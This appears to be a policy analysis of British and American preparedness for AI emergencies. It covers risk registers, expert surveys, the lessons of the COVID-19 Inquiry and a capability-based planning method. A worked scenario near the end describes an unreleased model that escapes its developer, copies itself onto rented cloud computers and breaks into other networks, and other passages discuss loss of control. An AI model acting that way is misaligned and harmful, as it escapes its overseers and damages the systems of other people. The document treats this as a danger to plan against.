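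Separate scores could understate this danger, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the chance of such a failure over five years is 1.5% without a race and 4.5% with one. Suppose also that the chance that the response then fails is 10% if people trust official warnings and 30% if they don't. The chance of a disaster is the chance of the initial failure multiplied by the chance that the response fails.

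| Conditions | System fails | Response fails | Disaster | British likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No race, high trust | 1.5% | 10% | 0.15% | 1 |
| Race, high trust | 4.5% | 10% | 0.45% | 2 |
| No race, low trust | 1.5% | 30% | 0.45% | 2 |
| Race and low trust | 4.5% | 30% | 1.35% | 3 |

The race and low trust each add 0.3 percentage points to the risk on their own, but together they add 1.2 points, twice the sum of their separate effects. A team that studied one problem while assuming the other was absent would find only a quarter of the combined effect.

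Some evidence supports the individual links. In written comments, the Delphi panel described race pressures as contributing to the most severe risks, and the World Economic Forum warns that misinformation weakens responses to crises. But nobody has measured how strong the links are, and a detailed story can seem more likely than it is because each step follows naturally from the last. Events could also break the chain. An early accident might frighten both countries into slowing down, and a water company that could disconnect the software automatically wouldn't have to convince the public first.

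### Why registers and surveys differ

The table compares the main sources. The results aren't on a common scale.

| Source | Who answered | Horizon | Threshold for catastrophe | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British register | officials, with expert review | two or five years | over 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds, in the UK | no score |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 272 AI risk specialists | five years | over 1 million deaths, $100 billion or comparable harm | at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
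| Institute for Security and Technology | 111 security professionals | to 2050 | at least 10 million deaths | 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance |
| World Economic Forum | over 1,300 experts in many fields | two and ten years | none | 30th, then 5th |
| 2022 tournament | AI specialists and superforecasters | to 2100 | human extinction | about 3% and 0.4% |

The Forum's results give the clearest evidence that the time horizon affects how AI ranks. The same people ranked AI 30th over two years and fifth over ten, so a register that covers only the next few years could leave AI out even if its authors shared the experts' long-term fears. The time horizon can't explain the gap between the register and the Delphi survey, though, because the survey uses the same five-year window as the register does for accidents.

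The threshold for deaths can't explain it either. The Delphi panel's threshold of a million deaths is far higher than the register's 1,000. If a million deaths were spread evenly across the world's population, about 8,000 would be in Britain, enough for the top impact score. If officials accepted even a 10% chance of such an event, it would sit beside the pandemic on the grid. But the panel's financial threshold is a $100 billion loss. Britain produces roughly 3% of world output, so its proportional share would be about $3 billion, which scores only 4 for impact. Some of the panel's catastrophes would therefore fall below the register's catastrophic level.

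Much of the remaining difference between the Delphi study and the registers comes from their purposes. The Delphi researchers wanted to know which risks deserve attention, and they could include slow political changes. Register officials look for emergencies that responders can prepare for. They haven't published a score for AI, so there is no low score that contradicts the panel.

Differences due to the choice of respondents are harder to classify. AI specialists may give high estimates because they know more about the technology, or because worried people are more likely to become AI risk specialists. The tournament suggests that different groups would disagree even with the same definitions and time horizon. The eightfold gap between its groups' extinction estimates is probably the best evidence that they really disagree about the world.

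Experts may also disagree about biological weapons. The Delphi panel gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe in five years. The biology experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% in 2028, or about 1.5% over five years at the same rate. Both groups could be right if most of the 21% comes from other weapons or from the cost of cyberattacks. If the Delphi panellists were thinking mainly of engineered pandemics, the two groups disagree by a factor of more than ten.

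Loss of control involves both kinds of difference. RAND's researchers found no compelling evidence in 2024 that AI could disempower humanity within 30 years, while a third of the security professionals expected an irreversible loss of control within ten years. The professionals' question was broader, since a single system that nobody could shut down might count even if it did little harm. They also answered two years later, when AI agents were much more capable. But someone who expects such a system within a decade can hardly regard the danger as a thought exercise, so the two groups probably disagree about more than definitions.

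## What a place in the register changes

In Britain, a danger listed among the register's acute risks gets a responsible department, a scenario to plan for and regular checks on the plans. AI has no acute entry of its own, and the government announced only in October 2026 that it was taking the first steps towards a plan for emergencies caused by AI agents. But an entry does not guarantee readiness. Britain was unready for COVID-19 even though it had ranked pandemic influenza at the top of its register for years.

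### From an entry to a plan

The department that owns a risk has to make sure the country can respond to it and recover. In a national power cut, for example, the energy department would work with the grid operator to restore electricity, while the health and education departments dealt with the effects on hospitals and schools. In an update on its response to the COVID-19 Inquiry, the UK Government (2025) says the Cabinet Office now shares the lead for emergencies this large and has written an internal plan for each catastrophic risk, with a rough threshold for taking charge.

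Officials also check whether the country could cope with the planning assumptions they draw from the scenarios. In 2026 they assessed 23 response capabilities this way. For the first time, a separate team looked for weaknesses in the assessment, according to the Cabinet Office's July report on its Resilience Action Plan. Officials run similar checks on local resilience forums, the partnerships of emergency services, councils and other bodies that plan for each area. The subjects of these checks include floods, power cuts, cyber attacks and excess deaths, but the report mentions no local check for AI.

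Some preparation is physical. In the National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), the Security Minister, Angela Eagle, told peers that Britain could rely on a domestic vaccine factory in another pandemic. Other tools are useful in many emergencies, such as the system that lets the government send a warning to every mobile phone in an area. In January 2026, the government sent two warnings to about 500,000 people in Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly.

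The government also plans one large national exercise a year from 2026 to 2030. Jarvis (2025), in *Emergencies*, wrote that officials choose subjects based on gaps in capability and weaknesses that affect many sectors. Risks whose assessed impact has risen sharply also get priority. Listing AI as an acute risk would therefore make an exercise on it more likely, but would not guarantee one.

The table compares preparations for a pandemic with the publicly known preparations for an AI emergency.

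| Step | Pandemic, UK | AI emergency, UK | AI emergency, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead body | health department and Cabinet Office | Cabinet Office is developing plans with other bodies | none named in the National Resilience Strategy |
| Planning scenario | disease X | none published | none published |
| Response capacity | hospitals, health agency, vaccine factory | specialist capability planned | task force still studying the threats |
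| National exercise | Exercise Pegasus, 2025 | none announced | Congress required one for catastrophes in general |
| Reporting | doctors must report certain diseases | bill before Parliament covers serious cyber attacks | state laws in California and, from January 2027, New York |

### AI emergency plans in late 2026

Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that the government was developing plans for AI agents that cause serious harm (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the digital department are helping. He said the government would set up a specialist capability to respond to major incidents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) explains that existing arrangements might not be enough because an incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread more widely than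 the emergencies governments are designed to handle.

The UK AI minister's announcement consisted mostly of promises of future work. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that it contained no timetable, no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers.

A week later, the government proposed changing its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Commentators disagree about how far the new clause goes. Miller, in *Cyber security*, writes that it lets the government gather information after a loss of control over an AI agent causes an incident, while companies can choose whether to report near misses. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers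 over foreign AI firms*, describes broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Both could be right if the clause covers many companies but applies only after an incident. On either reading, the clause helps officials investigate an AI system but doesn't help them stop it.

In September, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a last-resort power to shut down an AI model in an emergency, arguing that the government had no clear legal authority to do so. The government rejected the proposal, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model at home wouldn't prevent its misuse abroad, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026).

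AI has since gained more attention at the top of government. A taskforce under Lord Vallance reports to the prime minister, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which the prime minister will chair. The committee can settle disputes between departments, but it still needs people who can investigate an incident at any hour.

ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* describes a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions as AI-fuelled, though investigations were continuing. The register already covers cyber attacks, and the National Cyber Security Centre handles about 200 nationally significant incidents a year. Britain is therefore better prepared for people who attack with AI than for an AI system that nobody can stop.

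The United States also has gaps beyond its unfinished register. California has required developers to report serious incidents since January 2026. But *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that such laws assume the authority receiving the report can trace the cause, contain the system and repair the damage. The paper also cites a RAND outline for responding to loss of control and a study of gaps in federal preparedness. Both are researchers' proposals, not government plans.

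### What the pandemic entry achieved

Pandemic influenza topped the British register from 2008 to 2020, so it had a high score, a lead department and a national strategy, all of which an AI emergency lacks. Yet the preparations didn't allow for a virus spread widely by people without symptoms.

The COVID-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that officials had relied too heavily on one scenario, an influenza pandemic. They had planned mainly to cope with a disease's effects rather than to stop it spreading. The Inquiry also criticised them for paying too little attention to how one emergency could set off others, and to the people most at risk.

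The choice of scenario affects what a country buys and practises. A government that expects to treat the sick will store medicines and plan for crowded hospitals, but has less reason to build a system that can test millions of people and trace their contacts. Central plans can also be wrong about local needs. Eagle recalled that the government expected 8,000 or 9,000 people in the Wirral, the area she represents, to need shielding from the virus. The real number was three or four times higher, and local volunteers and food kitchens met much of the extra need.

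The government accepted much of the criticism. Its approach to pandemics now covers all five routes of transmission, and outside experts now challenge the assumptions behind its risk assessments. The government is also reviewing the scoring method so that officials consider several scenarios for each risk, with changes due from 2027.

The government rejected the Inquiry's call for an independent statutory body to oversee preparedness, and chose panels of outside experts instead. In 2025 it expected the panels to start work in April 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's July 2026 report, a pilot took place in December 2025 but the full programme had not yet launched.

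Without the influenza entry, Britain might have had even fewer plans in 2020, so the failure over COVID-19 is poor evidence that listing a risk is useless. But it shows that a high-ranking entry can lead planners to prepare for years for the wrong version of a danger. An AI entry based entirely on a model escaping from its developer could have the same effect if the real emergency came from thousands of authorised agents inside hospitals and banks.

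### Planning by capability

A government can avoid relying on a single scenario by asking what it would need in many different ones. The armed forces have long planned this way, and the Royal Academy of Engineering is working with the Cabinet Office on a pilot that applies a similar idea to national risks. Mengesha and colleagues proposed a version for AI in August 2026.

They start with four types of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyber attacks. Within each type, they vary three features, including whether anyone intended the harm and whether a person approved the decisive action. Each feature has two options, which gives eight combinations, and they look for a scenario to fit each one. This makes it harder to fill the list with similar scenarios. In an earlier American set of 15 planning scenarios, 12 were about terrorism.

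The next step is to list capabilities, each consisting of an action and a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. For every capability and scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

They also score its effectiveness (*E*) and its harmful side effects (*X*) from 1 to 3. A government can then choose a rule for setting priorities. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability's score is:

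number of scenarios in which it is needed, *E* ≥ 2 and *X* ≤ 2

The formula contains no probabilities. A capability scores well if it would help in many scenarios without doing severe harm.

In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 capabilities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. The order changed under a stricter rule that counted only capabilities able to change the outcome of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that test in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model already in use met it in 32%, the highest share.

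Loss of control was the hardest type of risk to improvise a response to. Some of its scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitutes, so a government with 11 of them might still fail. Responses to biological and cyber attacks made more use of existing institutions.

Mengesha and colleagues treat these results as tentative. Nobody outside the team rated the capabilities, and no capability received more than two ratings per scenario. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team chose the most severe, which may exaggerate the need for drastic measures. They also compared their scenarios with five possible AI futures from the Government Office for Science. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) describes these futures as a tool for testing policies. Every scenario fitted at least two of the futures, but only 14%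 fitted "Slow Burn".

The method can show that contact with developers is more widely useful than a shutdown power, but not whether either should get money that could go to flood defences. To decide that, a finance minister would still need some idea of how likely an AI emergency is. The likelihood matters less for measures that are very cheap or that would also help in other emergencies.

### An escaped model

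One example from Mengesha and colleagues is an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Suppose this happens on a Saturday night. The developer is American, some of the rented machines are in Britain, and the copies have started breaking into other companies' networks.

The table applies two of the method's questions to this case. The answers are illustrative and don't come from the pilot.

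| Capability | Could a government improvise it? | Does the response fail without it? | British position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the escape | no | yes | depends largely on companies reporting it |
| One body in charge | yes, but slowly | yes | plans in development |
| Authority to disconnect machines | no | yes, if companies refuse to act | no clear shutdown power, according to Clement-Jones |
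| Technical staff | no | yes | over 100 specialists at the AI Security Institute, mainly testing models |
| Contact with developers and cloud companies | partly | yes | existing links through model testing |
| Keeping essential services running | yes | no | existing plans for cyber attacks and power cuts |

The first difficulty would be finding out that a model had escaped. After the attack on Hugging Face, the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to Narayan to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require companies that run essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Copies of the model might have been running for a day by then, and the rule might not require a developer to report an escaped model that had not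 yet attacked an essential service.

Officials would then need to disconnect the machines. The Civil Contingencies Act lets ministers make emergency regulations in the most serious cases, but they would lose time if they had to work out the legal details that night. Even clear legal authority would cover only the machines in Britain. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so an agreed procedure with them and the US government could be more useful than a British off switch. This supports part of the government's case against the switch, but it isn't a reason for officials to lack clear authority over machines in Britain.

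Other scenarios would change the priorities. In an AI-assisted biological attack, a developer could check whether its model had helped the attacker. If a fake recording of a candidate appeared on polling day, a developer might be able to tell whether its system had made it. Contact with developers would therefore help in all three cases and score 3 under the no-regret rule, while disconnecting machines would help mainly with the escaped model and score 1. A government that cared most about the worst case would still want the power to disconnect machines, because that might be the only way to stop the copies from spreading.

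### A separate entry or general preparedness

The best argument for an acute AI entry is that it would make a department accountable for an emergency plan. Eagle defended the current system by arguing that the people who know a sector best should prepare for its emergencies. But no department has had settled responsibility for AI since the government broke up its technology department in July. The department that owned an AI entry would have to keep the plan up to date even after ministers had turned to other issues.

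An entry could also prompt this work before an accident happens. Roger Hargreaves, the official in charge of civil contingencies, told the same committee that businesses became much more interested in resilience after cyber attacks on Marks & Spencer and Jaguar Land Rover. Similarly, ministers were able to plan for AI agents without an entry, but they announced the plan three months after the attack on Hugging Face.

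Supporters of general preparedness can point to the influenza plans and to the many consequences that emergencies share. Eagle also warned against planning in too much detail, because every crisis is different. But backup generators don't help anyone find copies of a model on rented computers, and general plans don't settle who should look for them.

Neither approach has a published cost. An AI entry would mostly take officials' and experts' time at first. A national exercise would cost more, and an exercise on AI would use a slot that could have gone to another risk. General preparedness can be expensive because much of the extra capacity sits idle in normal times, but some measures are cheap. For example, the government is spending £3.5 million in 2026–27 to strengthen emergency planning in five local areas.

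Mengesha and colleagues consider two steps "relatively budget-neutral": choosing a lead institution for each type of AI crisis, and checking in advance that it has working contacts with developers, suppliers and foreign regulators. This is their judgement rather than a costing. They cite research by Chatham House, a British think tank, which found that the networks used in the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyber attack and the pandemic formed during those emergencies, when delay did the most harm. A permanent technical team would cost more, and the case for it depends more on how likely an AI emergency is.

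Britain could take both steps without adding AI to the register. But the national check on the 23 response capabilities uses the worst-case scenarios for acute risks. If none of those scenarios involves an AI system that people can't stop, officials could complete the check without asking who would try to stop one.
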